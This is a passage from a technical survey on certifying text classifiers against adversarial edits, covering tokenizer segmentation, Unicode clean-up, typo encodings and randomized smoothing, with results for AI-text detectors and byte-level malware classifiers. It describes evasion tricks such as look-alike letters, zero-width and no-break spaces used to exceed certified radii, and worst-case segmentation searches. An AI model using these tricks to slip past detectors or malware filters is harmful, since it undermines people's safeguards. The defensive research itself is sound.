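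A larger character radius usually doesn't help either. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps spaces, so decoding its tokens always restores the original string. A tokenizer of this kind never produces a non-canonical sequence from any string, so no character radius can include one. The toy tokenizer is an exception because it discards spaces. It turns "gr eat" into the same tokens as the re-cut, so a certificate that allows one inserted space also covers the re-cut.

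Certificates on token sequences can cover different segmentations of the same string. A token Levenshtein radius of 2 covers the re-cut, and a radius of 5 covers all seven segmentations of the film sentence. Interval bounds do not cover the re-cut because it adds a token. A classifier that always reads single bytes avoids the problem, since each string has only one byte sequence.

### How much accuracy models lose

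Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 mostly English benchmarks. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three such models on six tasks in 27 languages. Both teams left the text unchanged and replaced its canonical segmentation with either a random one or single characters. The table shows the average share of the original score that each model lost.

| Study | Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
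|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues describe the models as surprisingly robust, since the models had never been trained on such sequences. But the results vary widely around the averages. On BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions make it close to ordinary text classification, random segmentation lowered Llama's accuracy from 86.2% to 67.0%. The share of the score retained also overstates robustness on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns points. On school science questions with four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 48.4%. It kept 57% of its original score but only 39%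 of its original lead over random guessing.

Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much in the multilingual study. Language is only one possible reason, because the tasks and the random segmentations also differed. Zheng and colleagues only split canonical tokens further, while Ghosh and Jyothi drew from all possible segmentations, including those that move a token boundary. In Ghosh and Jyothi's study, languages whose words break into more tokens were more sensitive. They left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits these almost into single characters, which leaves few alternatives to test.

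In the English study, the more accurate models were also more robust. This did not hold across languages, where Gemma scored highest on canonical input but its scores fell more than Qwen's when the text was split into single characters.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the robustness to instruction tuning. Models that had only been pretrained wrote garbled text when the prompt was split into single-character tokens. Fine-tuning for a narrow task may therefore produce a more fragile model, and Steger and colleagues report results consistent with this. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on questions about spelling, such as which of four words contains the most b's. It answered 94.0% of questions correctly with canonical tokenization and 64.2% with random segmentations.

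They then searched for the most harmful segmentation of each question. Their program starts from the canonical sequence, tries every segmentation a short distance away, moves to the one that most favours a wrong answer, and repeats until no nearby segmentation favours a wrong answer more. Accuracy fell to 6.1%, so an average over random segmentations is a poor guide to the worst case.

Training on random segmentations helped a great deal. With StochasTok at one split for every two tokens, the model scored 94.8% on canonical input and half a percentage point less on random segmentations. Drawing training segmentations uniformly from all those with a given number of splits gave the best protection against the search, with 69.6% accuracy. Like any accuracy under attack, this is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. In a test with a much smaller model and other spelling tasks, accuracy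 was 43% when the search started from the canonical sequence and 38% when it started from a random one. Spelling questions are also an unusual test, because splitting a word reveals its letters to the model.

### A bound on the effect of changed tokens

Steger and colleagues also derive a theoretical bound. They consider the largest change in a model's output over all segmentations within k token edits, and prove that its average over inputs is at most

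γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k.

Here W is the matrix of token embeddings, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and d is the dimension of each embedding. The values of C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the weights in the rest of the network.

The proof represents each token as a column of zeros with a single 1 in the row for that token. Replacing a token moves the 1 to another row, which changes the column by √2. Replacing k tokens changes the whole array by at most √(2k). The embedding step multiplies this change by at most ‖W‖, and the rest of the network multiplies the result by at most (d/(d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂.

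This argument assumes that both sequences have the same length and differ in at most k positions. Some pairs of segmentations do, such as the two four-token versions of "Hypnopaturist", but many do not. The toy tokenizer splits "great film" into great, f, i, l, m. Splitting "great" in two moves every later token one place to the right. The paper's distance counts only inserted tokens, so k is 2 and the proof assumes a change of at most √4 = 2. If the software pads the shorter sequence to six tokens, all six positions differ, and the change is √12, or about 3.5.

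The theorem's formula also omits the number of tokens, n, which appears in one term of C₁ in the proof. For a text of 300 tokens, this term should be 300 times as large as the theorem implies.

Even a corrected bound would not certify individual inputs, because γ limits only the average of the largest changes across inputs. If that average is 0.1, the output could still change by 1 for one input in ten. A certificate would have to compare the largest possible change for one input with the gap between its two highest scores. Steger and colleagues use the bound to compare the robustness of models. The bound also covers only single-layer networks, while the smallest model in their experiments has eight layers.

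### Re-encoding every input

A system can convert each incoming token sequence back to text and tokenize that text again. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* explains that a sequence is canonical exactly when these two steps leave it unchanged. With GPT-2's tokenizer, "tha, n, ks" becomes "thanks", and "Th, ing" becomes "T, hing". The classifier then receives only canonical sequences, so a certificate on strings applies again. This requires one extra tokenization per input.

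The round trip works only if decoding restores the original text. The toy tokenizer discards spaces, so its canonical tokens for "sea trip" decode to "seatrip", which has different tokens. BERT's unknown token causes a similar problem, since it could stand for many different words. With such tokenizers, the system has to keep the original string and tokenize that.

Like normalization, re-encoding must come after any texts are joined, because joining two canonical sequences, such as "gr" and "eat", can produce a non-canonical one. Jiang and Gong prove that removing tokens from the end of a canonical BPE sequence always leaves a canonical sequence. A language model can therefore avoid non-canonical output if each step allows only tokens that keep the sequence canonical. Chatzi and colleagues found that this restriction had little effect on performance or running time.

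Re-encoding must use the same tokenizer that the proof assumes. If LLBPE did the re-encoding, it would miss merges at block boundaries again. Re-encoding also undoes useful deliberate choices, such as grouping digits from the right. A developer who wants to keep that grouping can define it as the canonical tokenization and prove the certificate for it.

### Certifying every segmentation

The alternative is to accept any segmentation and prove that all of them receive the same label. If Seg(u) is the set of all segmentations of the string u, the coverage condition becomes

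Seg(N(s)) ⊆ C for every s in R.

Such a certificate would cover missed merges, different merge methods and random tokenization if they all use the same vocabulary, but it would not cover a tokenizer with new tokens.

For a classifier that adds up one score per token, this takes little computation. The program modifies the counting method to keep the lowest total score up to each position instead of adding the numbers of segmentations. With the scores from the earlier example, it examines nine edges and finds a minimum of −3 for "great", so certification correctly fails.

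This shortcut doesn't work for a transformer, because each token's contribution depends on all the others. Geh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any segmentation of a string exceeds a given probability under a language model is NP-complete. Their result concerns probabilities rather than labels, but it shows that an extreme segmentation can be hard to find even when a compact diagram represents all of them.

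A certificate in token Levenshtein distance covers every segmentation of a text if its radius is large enough, but the necessary radius grows with the length of the text. If a news item consists of 38 five-letter words and each is a single token, splitting it into letters takes 190 token edits. A certificate with that radius would also have to cover completely different news items, so it could not hold for a useful classifier.

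The model must also give all these segmentations the same label, which may require special training. Fine-tuning on random segmentations did not reduce the accuracy of Steger and colleagues' Llama model on canonical input. However, pretraining a model with 50 million parameters on them raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 29.8 to 53.1 on canonical text.

Checking every segmentation can be practical when the set is smaller. In the film sentence, a single block boundary changes the tokens only if it falls inside "great", which allows four non-canonical sequences. In a longer text with blocks of 128 bytes, the position of the first boundary determines all the others, so these boundaries can produce at most 128 segmentations. A program can classify each one and certify the prediction against missed merges without computing any bounds. If attackers can also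 make typos, the program has to repeat this for every permitted string.

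## Mapping many strings to one encoding

Re-encoding makes the re-cut harmless because every segmentation of "great" becomes the same token sequence before the classifier runs. The same argument works for any group of strings. Let α be a deterministic function that rewrites a string, and let h be everything that comes after it, including the tokenizer and the network. If α(s) = α(s′), then

h(α(s)) = h(α(s′)),

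because h receives the same input both times. The argument needs no bounds on the network, and the number of edits between s and s′ doesn't matter. If α deletes zero-width spaces, for example, a thousand of them have no more effect than one. As long as the permitted edits never change the encoding, certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

The guarantee holds if the deployed system uses the same α as the proof, applies it to the complete string, and passes only the resulting encoding to later steps. Some systems deliberately use information from the original string as well. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a study of detectors for AI-generated text, Shill and Nandi (2026) mention a detector whose classifier also receives the difference between the raw text and its normalized form. This may help catch manipulated text, but two strings with the same encoding can then get different labels.

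The guarantee does not depend on how the classifier was trained. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) trains its detector on raw text and normalizes only the texts it later classifies, because normalizing the training data removed the altered examples the detector could learn from.

### Cleaning up characters

Unicode normalization and skeletons map many strings to one encoding, so a change that they undo can't affect the prediction. The normalization form NFKC doesn't undo look-alike substitutions. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), a look-alike attack on a detector succeeded in 41% of cases with or without NFKC.

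Shill and Nandi tested a stronger clean-up on nine detectors. It deletes zero-width characters, replaces look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applies NFKC. When an attack inserted zero-width characters into human-written documents, one detector flagged 98.5% of them as AI-generated. With the clean-up, it flagged 1.0%, the same as for unaltered text.

The results for look-alikes show why the encodings must be exactly equal. After the clean-up, the documents had an average similarity of 0.988 to the originals, based on three-character sequences, but only 31% were identical. The attack replaces the capital I with either a Greek or a Cyrillic letter, and the table lists only the Greek one. The detectors recovered most of their performance, but this missing pair removes the guarantee for about two thirds of the documents.

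For zero-width characters, 97% of the documents were identical to the originals. The other 3% differed only because NFKC also rewrote characters in the original text. The guarantee still applies to these documents because it compares α(s′) with α(s), not with s.

Cleaning text with the Unicode Consortium's full table changed 15% of unaltered documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors flag more human-written text. Shill and Nandi used the detectors as published, without retraining them on cleaned text, which might reduce this effect.

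Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added a clean-up step to a Polish classifier for harmful content without retraining it. The step cut the number of predictions that changed under attack by two thirds. If the original and attacked texts both pass through such a step, the prediction can change only if their encodings still differ.

Cyrillic text loses more distinctions than English does. The Russian word "сор" (litter) has the skeleton "cop", so a classifier for both languages can't distinguish it from the English word. Even in a classifier for Russian alone, the table creates words that mix alphabets. In "хорошо" (good), it replaces every о with a Latin o but leaves letters without a Latin look-alike unchanged. A tokenizer trained on ordinary Russian will rarely have tokens for such mixtures. The clean-up in *DeBERTa-ConPara* also removes combining marks, which turns й into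 и, so the singular "мой" (my) and its plural "мои" become the same word.

That clean-up also applies its look-alike table before it removes the marks. In "grёat", written with the Cyrillic ё, removing the dots therefore leaves a Cyrillic е unless the table lists ё separately. The skeleton procedure avoids this by splitting accented characters first.

### Chains of synonyms

The Unicode Consortium's table links the Coptic letter ⲥ to the Latin c through a similar Greek letter. The Consortium acknowledges that such chains can make its test for confusability too inclusive. Any encoding has this problem because equality is transitive. If A must have the same encoding as B, and B the same as C, then A and C must also have the same encoding.

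Mapping many strings to one encoding works badly for synonyms. Jia and colleagues considered giving all words linked by substitution a single representation, which would have made interval bounds unnecessary. But 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would have ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". That group contained about three quarters of the 25,611 words with at least one substitute. The remaining 24,389 words in the vocabulary had no substitutes, so they needed no protection.

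Interval bounds avoid this because they certify one text at a time, so a classifier can label "good" and "bad" differently. Its label changes somewhere along the chain between them, and the texts near that point get no certificate. Equal encodings give a guarantee for every text at once, so the label can't change anywhere along the chain.

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) splits chains of synonyms into groups that each share a code. Each word takes the code of its closest synonym that already has one, or becomes its own code if none does. It then passes that code to its synonyms that don't have one yet. In the chain "good", "fine", "passable", "poor", each word is a synonym of the next. If the program starts with "good", then "fine" gets the same code. If it processes "poor" next, "poor" and "passable" share a second code. "Fine" and "passable" are synonyms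 but now have different codes, so swapping them changes the classifier's input, and the encoding doesn't guarantee the same prediction.

### Grouping words by their typos

Typos can produce smaller groups. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows one typo in every word, which can insert, delete or substitute a letter or swap two neighbouring letters, but must leave the first and last letters unchanged. Under these rules, "great" has 181 typos, and the film sentence has about 144 million variants.

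The vocabulary consists of the 100,000 most frequent English words that also appear in a standard set of word vectors. The method links two words if they have a typo in common, and in its strict version, all words connected by a chain of links share one encoding. A misspelling that isn't in the vocabulary gets the encoding of the most frequent word it could have come from, and a string that isn't a typo of any listed word gets a special code. Each group is represented by its most frequent word, so BERT receives ordinary English words and the misspellings never reach its tokenizer.

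Typos can't change a word's first or last letter, so "good" and "bad" can never be in the same group. Without this rule they would be, because deleting an o turns "good" into "god", and one substitution turns either "god" or "bad" into "gad". But even with the rule, the groups merge many words that matter. "Great" and "get" can both become the typo "gret", and "lovely" is one letter away from "lonely". Any two three-letter words with the same first and last letters, such as "bad" and "bed", are one substitution apart.

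A second version allows a word's typos to have more than one encoding if this keeps important words apart. It balances two quantities. Stability is

−Σ ρ(w)·n(w),

where ρ(w) is the frequency of word w and n(w) is the number of encodings that w and its typos can have. Fidelity measures how well the encodings preserve the differences between words:

−Σ ρ(w)·‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Here v(w) is a vector with a 1 in the position for w and zeros elsewhere, and μ(w) is the average of these vectors over the word's group, weighted by frequency. The program starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger most increases γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability, and stops when no merger would increase this sum. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.3.

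Merging two single words with frequencies p and q lowers fidelity by 2pq/(p + q), which is large only if both words are frequent. In one of the paper's examples, "at" and "about" have no typo in common, but the rare word "abet" shares typos with both. Suppose "at" occurs 5,000 times per million words, "about" 2,500 times and "abet" once. Merging "abet" with either of the other words lowers fidelity by about 2 and raises stability by 1. With γ = 0.3, the weighted gain is 0.7 and the weighted loss is 0.6, so the program merges "abet" with one of them. Merging the two remaining groups would also raise stability by 1, but it would lower fidelity by about 3,333, so "at" and "about" stay separate.

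### Checking every encoding

In the second version, a sentence's variants can have different encodings, but there are usually few of them. If three words have two possible encodings each and the others have one, the sentence has eight encodings. The program classifies all eight and certifies the sentence if they get the same label. Unlike interval bounds, this gives exact robust accuracy, except that Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of test examples with more than 10,000 encodings as errors. On average over six language tasks, 46% of examples had a single encoding, compared with 62% in the strict version.

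They compared both versions with ordinary BERT, with BERT also trained on copies of the data containing random typos, and with a learned spelling corrector from *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). The table shows averages over the six tasks.

| System | Unaltered text | Under a search attack | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
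| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
| Spelling corrector and BERT | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| Strict groups and BERT | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Balanced groups and BERT | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The attack tried only a tiny fraction of the permitted typos, so the true worst case for the first three systems is probably much lower. The guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points. The averages also combine very different results across tasks. Worst-case accuracy with balanced groups was 80.7% for film reviews but 49.8% on RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another and random guessing would be right about half the time. Limiting the attacker to four misspelled words per text didn't help, because four were enough to reduce accuracy on every task to its worst case.

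The comparison doesn't include adversarial training, in which a model learns from typos chosen to cause errors. Jones and colleagues point out that the usual gradient-based method can't be applied to BERT because typos change the number of tokens. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes methods that change a particular model's loss from methods that train on adversarial examples. Neither kind gives any guarantee about typos left out of training.

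Encodings work better when the permitted changes already divide words into separate groups. If an attacker can rearrange all the letters of a word except the first and last, the encoding can be the first letter, the inner letters in alphabetical order, and the last letter. "Form" and "from" then share an encoding, but no chains arise, because rearranging a word twice gives nothing that a single permitted rearrangement couldn't. With this encoding, average accuracy was 81.4% both on unaltered text and in the worst case. The same kind of attack reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

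The guarantee for typos covers only one edit per word, and it doesn't cover changes to the first or last letter or to word boundaries. It also depends on the vocabulary. An unlisted surname such as "Grent" would get the same encoding as "great" because it looks like a typo of that word. Typos of an unlisted word can get different encodings, even in the strict version.

Character clean-up and typo groups can be combined, provided the clean-up comes first. The next table shows which of the six example edits leave the encoding unchanged. It uses the strict typo groups and a clean-up that deletes zero-width spaces and replaces the Cyrillic а.

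| Edit | Clean-up | Typo groups | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "excellent" | no | no | no |
| Typo: "grwat" | no | yes | yes |
| Split: "gre at" | no | no | no |
| Look-alike: Cyrillic а | yes | no | yes |
| Invisible: zero-width space | yes | no | yes |
| Re-cut: "gr" and "eat" | only with re-encoding | only with re-encoding | only with re-encoding |

With both, an attacker can add any number of zero-width spaces and one typo to every word without changing the prediction. Handling the split would require an encoding that deletes all spaces, but then "not able" and "notable" would have the same encoding. The 2026 clean-up methods described above extend the idea to more characters, but they don't group misspelled words, and their robustness has been measured under attack but not proven.

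### Spelling correctors

A perfect spelling corrector would be better than typo groups because it would use context to restore the original word without merging "lovely" and "lonely", but real correctors make mistakes. Pruthi and colleagues placed a recurrent neural network that recognizes misspelled words in front of a BERT sentiment classifier. A single adversarial character edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The corrector raised it to 75%, which was better than adversarial training or standard spell checkers achieved.

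They also found that better word recognition doesn't always make the classifier more robust. If a corrector restores 180 of the 181 typos of "great" but turns the last one into a different word, an attacker can use that one typo. A corrector that turns "great" and all its typos into "greet" is always wrong, but none of those typos can change the classifier's prediction.

A corrector also maps strings to strings, so it guarantees the same prediction for all variants that it maps to the same output. If the outputs differ, a program has to find every possible output and classify each one. With typo groups, it can look up the encodings of each word separately. A recurrent corrector's output for one word can depend on the other words, so the program has to run it on whole sentences. This is manageable for the 464 variants of the film sentence with exactly one typo. If every word may contain a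 typo, the program has to run the corrector on all 144 million variants, unless it can bound the outputs another way.

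## Certificates from random deletion of words or bytes

Spelling correctors and transformers are hard to certify because most proofs have to track their internal computations. Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the classifier's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the classifier on each, and outputs the most common label. Two similar texts have many altered copies in common, so the proportion of copies that receive each label can't differ much between them.

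Let h be the original classifier, called the base classifier, and let Z(x) be a random copy of the text x. The score of a label y is the probability that h gives this label to a copy:

p_y(x) = P( h(Z(x)) = y ).

The smoothed classifier outputs the label with the highest score. The certificate applies to this classifier and not to h.

### Random synonyms and random masks

SAFER, by Ye and colleagues, makes its copies by replacing each word with a random one from a list of up to 100 similar words. A word's list overlaps with its synonym's, so the original text and the attacked text can produce some of the same copies. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the smallest overlaps, as fractions of a list, at the positions an attacker may change, no score can change by more than 1 − q₁·q₂·… The top label is safe if it leads the runner-up by more than twice this amount. With ten such positions and overlaps of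 95%, a score can change by at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, so the lead must exceed about 0.80.

Because h is a black box, the method also works for large models. With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%. With a small convolutional network it was 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the interval method of Jia and colleagues. A typo such as "grwat" is not on any synonym list, so these certificates don't cover it. Ye and colleagues suggest adding the unknown-word token to every list, but they call this naive and don't test it.

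RanMASK, a 2023 method by Zeng and colleagues, replaces randomly chosen words with a mask symbol. It needs no synonym lists and covers any substitution, including typos, up to a certified Hamming distance.

Inserting one word voids both kinds of certificate. Every masked copy of "the film was great" has four positions, while those of "the film was really great" have five. The two texts therefore have no masked copies in common, and the vote on one gives no information about the vote on the other.

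### Deleting words and closing the gaps

In *RS-Del* (2023), Huang and colleagues delete each unit of the input with probability p and join the remaining units. In their experiments, the units were the bytes of program files. A year later, their *CERT-ED* applied the method to words separated by white space and extended the certificate to more than two labels. Texts of different lengths can become identical after deletion. For example, both "the film was great" and "the film was really great" can become "film great".

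The certified radius depends on how often deletion makes the original and altered texts identical. Suppose an attacker changes "great" to "grwat" in a long review, and a program deletes the same random positions from a copy of each version. With probability p, it deletes the changed word, and the classifier h gives the two identical copies the same label. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, so no score changes by more than 1 − p. If the attacker changes r words, the program deletes all of them with probability p^r, so no score changes by more than 1 − p^r.

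In the worst case, the top score μ falls by this amount and the runner-up score μ′ rises by the same amount. The top label still wins if

μ − μ′ > 2(1 − p^r), or equivalently p^r > (2 + μ′ − μ)/2.

Because p is below 1, p^r shrinks as r grows. The certified radius is therefore

r = log_p( (2 + μ′ − μ)/2 ), rounded down.

If a word is inserted, the program deletes it with probability p, leaving an ordinary random copy of the original text. The top score is then at least pμ, and the runner-up score is at most pμ′ + 1 − p. The lead is therefore at least p(μ − μ′) − (1 − p), which is never less than the μ − μ′ − 2(1 − p) guaranteed after a substitution. Whenever the formula gives a radius of at least 1, removing a word also reduces the guaranteed lead by no more than a substitution does. The formula therefore covers every mix of r insertions, deletions and substitutions.

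The general proof in *RS-Del* uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of units that both inputs contain in the same order. Random deletion can turn either input into any copy made only from these units, and the probabilities of producing that copy from each input differ by a known factor. Huang and colleagues use this approach, which gives a somewhat loose bound, because the standard tool for smoothing proofs, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, is intractable for edit distance.

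If the vote is unanimous, the scores are 1 and 0. With p = 0.9, the formula gives log₀.₉(0.5) = 6.58, so the radius is 6, the largest possible for any text at this deletion rate. After six substitutions, 0.9⁶ = 53% of the copies contain none of the new words and keep their label. After seven, only 48% do, so the original label would lose the vote if the base classifier changed its answer whenever a copy contained a new word. The largest possible radius is 3 for p = 0.8 and 13 for p = 0.95.

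The table shows the lead, μ − μ′, that each radius requires.

| Radius | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 6 | impossible | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 13 | impossible | impossible | 0.97 |

A high deletion rate makes short texts impossible to classify. With p = 0.9, the program deletes all four words of "the film was great" in 66% of the copies. The base classifier gives every empty text the same label, so that label gets the majority of votes for any text of up to six words. *CERT-ED* includes a test with p = 0.99, which raises this limit to 68 words. The news items in AG-News average only 38 words, and accuracy fell to 25%, the same as always choosing one label when four topics are equally common.

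Even where the vote works well, the certified set contains texts with a different meaning. If a one-line positive review has a certificate of radius 1, the classifier must also label it "positive" when "terrible" replaces "great". Huang and colleagues suggest that smoothing reduces accuracy more on film reviews than on their other four datasets because a single word can change a review's sentiment.

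### Estimating the vote

There are more than 10⁶⁹ ways to delete words from a 231-word review, so a program can only estimate the scores. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies with random deletions to choose the label and another 4,000 to bound the scores. They report a radius of zero if the two samples give different labels.

In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) compute a lower bound for the top score and an upper bound for the runner-up's score, giving each bound half of the permitted 5% error. If 3,900 of 4,000 copies are classified as positive and the rest as negative, the bounds are about 0.970 and 0.030. The lead is then at least 0.94, just enough to certify radius 6 with p = 0.9.

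Even if the classifier gives all 4,000 copies the same label, this proves only that the top score is at least 0.9991. At a deletion rate of p = 0.5, radius 1 would require a perfect score, so it can't be certified from these samples. *CERT-ED* reports a median radius of zero at this rate on all five datasets.

The 95% confidence level applies to each text separately, so on average the sampling produces too large a radius for at most 5% of texts, and in practice usually for fewer.

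The certificate also applies to the exact vote, while a deployed system estimates the vote from a random sample of copies for each input. After six edits with p = 0.9, the correct label might keep only 53% of the copies. With two labels, the majority vote would then be wrong about 2% of the time with 1,000 copies and about 26% of the time with 100. Taking fewer copies to save computation therefore weakens the guarantee near the edge of the certified radius.

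Certifying one text takes 5,000 runs of the base classifier. On an A100 graphics processor, this took an average of 2.4 seconds for an AG-News item and 3.3 seconds for an IMDB review. RanMASK took longer, at 4.0 and 13.3 seconds, because its masked copies are as long as the original, while deletion with p = 0.9 removes nine tenths of the words.

### Why the tokenizer inside the classifier does not matter

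*AdaptDel* splits the text at white space, deletes words, and joins the remaining words into a string. It tokenizes the string only after this, using the tokenizer of RoBERTa, the BERT-like model that serves as the base classifier.

The tokenizer is therefore part of h, and the proof assumes only that h gives identical strings the same label. The tokenizer never processes "grwat" if the program deletes it. If it stays in the copy, the proof already allows for the worst possible label, however many tokens "grwat" becomes. No constants are needed to convert a token radius into a character radius. The argument also works for a tokenizer that segments at random, since a copy that both texts share has the same chance of each label.

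A developer who changes the tokenizer has to repeat the vote because the scores may change, but the formula stays the same. The coverage condition now concerns only the steps before deletion, which are the rule for splitting the text into units and any earlier clean-up.

The unit of deletion matters because the radius is measured in that unit. If the program deleted subword tokens instead of words, one typo could again count as four or five edits.

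### The six edits in words

When the unit is a word, any change inside one word counts as one edit, even if it inserts a thousand characters, as long as none of them is white space. Only two of the six examples count differently. The split counts as two edits, as does joining two words, and the re-cut counts as zero if the system converts token numbers back to text before splitting the text into words.

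An attacker can exceed any of these radii by making an easy change to many words. A script can put a look-alike letter into every word of a 231-word review, which counts as 231 changes. Altering seven words, or 3% of the review, is enough to exceed the ceiling of 6.

If a clean-up step undoes look-alikes, they use none of the certified radius, which leaves all of it for typos. The step can run before the deletion or inside the base classifier, as long as it cleans each word separately. Where it runs matters when cleaning changes the number of words. For example, SentencePiece's default rule turns a zero-width space into an ordinary space. Inserting a zero-width space into "great" therefore counts as two word edits if the rule runs before the deletion, because the word splits in two, but as one if it runs inside the base classifier. Inserting the Arabic character that NFKC expands into four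 words into a word counts as four edits if cleaning runs before the deletion and one if it runs inside the base classifier.

### Which characters separate words

*CERT-ED* specifies a white-space tokenizer but does not list the characters that count as white space, and common software offers several rules. Python's split function, called without arguments, splits at ordinary spaces, line breaks and the no-break space (U+00A0), but not at the zero-width space. When set to split only at the ordinary space, it leaves no-break spaces inside words.

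If an attacker replaces every space in a 231-word review with a no-break space, the review looks the same on screen, but under the narrow rule it becomes a single word, which counts as 231 edits. Doubling a space counts as one edit under the narrow rule, because Python then returns an empty word between the two spaces. Under the broad rule, both changes count as zero edits.

A longer list of separators can be worse. If the list includes the zero-width space, inserting one into "great" counts as 2 edits instead of 1. A developer can avoid this by deleting zero-width spaces before splitting the text. The live service has to use the same rule as the certification script, because a different rule produces different copies and therefore a different smoothed classifier.

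Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the program might treat a whole sentence as one word and delete it all at once. The five datasets in *CERT-ED* are all in English. Huang and colleagues point out that the deletion unit can also be a character. That would suit such languages, but several changes within one word would then count as several edits instead of one.

### The six edits in bytes

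The next table compares the two units at a certified radius of 6. It shows how many times an attacker could make each edit, each time in a different word, without exceeding that radius.

| Edit | Radius of 6 words | Radius of 6 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym: "excellent" | 6 | 0 |
| Typo: "grwat" | 6 | 6 |
| Split: "gre at" | 3 | 6 |
| Look-alike: Cyrillic а | 6 | 3 |
| Invisible: zero-width space | 6 | 2 |
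| Re-cut, converted back to text | unlimited | unlimited |

Deleting bytes is better than deleting words only for edits that add or remove spaces, and it damages the copies more. With a deletion probability of p = 0.9, word deletion leaves about 23 intact words of a 231-word review, while byte deletion leaves roughly 130 scattered letters. The word "great" survives whole in one copy out of 100,000 under byte deletion. None of the three deletion papers tests byte deletion on ordinary prose.

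Program files are much longer. In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues smoothed MalConv, a convolutional network that takes the raw bytes of files as input and classifies them as malicious or benign. They trained it on files with random deletions because a normally trained model usually performs poorly on them. Without smoothing, MalConv's accuracy was 98.9% on Sleipnir2, a collection of Windows programs. The ceilings in the last column follow from the formula.

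| Deletion rate | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius equals the ceiling at deletion rates up to 99% and is just below it at higher rates. The vote on a typical file is therefore almost unanimous, and the deletion rate determines the radius. The one-byte shortfall at 99.5% is consistent with sampling error, since even a unanimous vote over 4,000 copies gives a radius of 137.

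A radius of 137 bytes is a small share of the file. The median share was 0.0555%, which corresponds to a file of about 247,000 bytes. Deleting 99.5% of such a file still leaves the network more than 1,200 bytes. But a radius of this size can still matter. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of files, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule in 83% of the matches, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with fewer than 128 edits.

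Results were weaker on VTFeed, a second collection of Windows programs. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% at a deletion rate of 97%, and to 86.9% at 99%.

A defender can also increase the radius for one label by reducing it for the other. This is useful because attackers want malware to pass as harmless and have little reason to do the opposite. If the system calls a file malicious when at least 5% of its copies get that label, then at a deletion rate of 99.5% the ceiling on the radius rises to 597 bytes for malicious files and falls to 10 for harmless ones. By adjusting such thresholds, Huang and colleagues reached a median radius of 582 bytes for malicious files without losing accuracy. The same method would suit a spam filter.

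### Deletion compared with masking on text

*CERT-ED* compares random deletion to RanMASK on five datasets. IMDB and AG-News are standard tests, and the others cover email spam (Spam-assassin) and unreliable or satirical news (LUN and SatNews). Both methods used RoBERTa, fine-tuned on text with random deletions or masks. The table shows accuracy on unaltered text, followed by the median certified radius in words.

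| Dataset (average words) | Rate | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (38) | 80% | 94.84% | 93.91%, radius 2 | 93.33%, radius 2 |
| IMDB (231) | 90% | 93.47% | 86.87%, radius 2 | 88.26%, radius 2 |
| Spam-assassin (228) | 90% | 98.02% | 97.65%, radius 6 | 97.81%, radius 6 |
| LUN (270) | 90% | 99.16% | 97.91%, radius 6 | 98.28%, radius 6 |
| SatNews (385) | 95% | 94.22% | 90.10%, radius 7 | 92.07%, radius 8 |

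RanMASK and CERT-ED have equal median radii on four datasets, but RanMASK's radius covers only substitutions, while CERT-ED's also covers insertions and deletions, so deletion covers more kinds of changes at about the same accuracy. On Spam-assassin and LUN, the median is again the highest possible at a rate of 90%. On IMDB it is 2, which covers two misspelled words or one word split in two.

AG-News, which has the shortest texts, is the exception. At a 90% rate, RanMASK reached 92.43% accuracy and a median radius of 4, compared with 91.72% and 3 for deletion. Masks preserve a text's length and word positions, which may help when few words remain.

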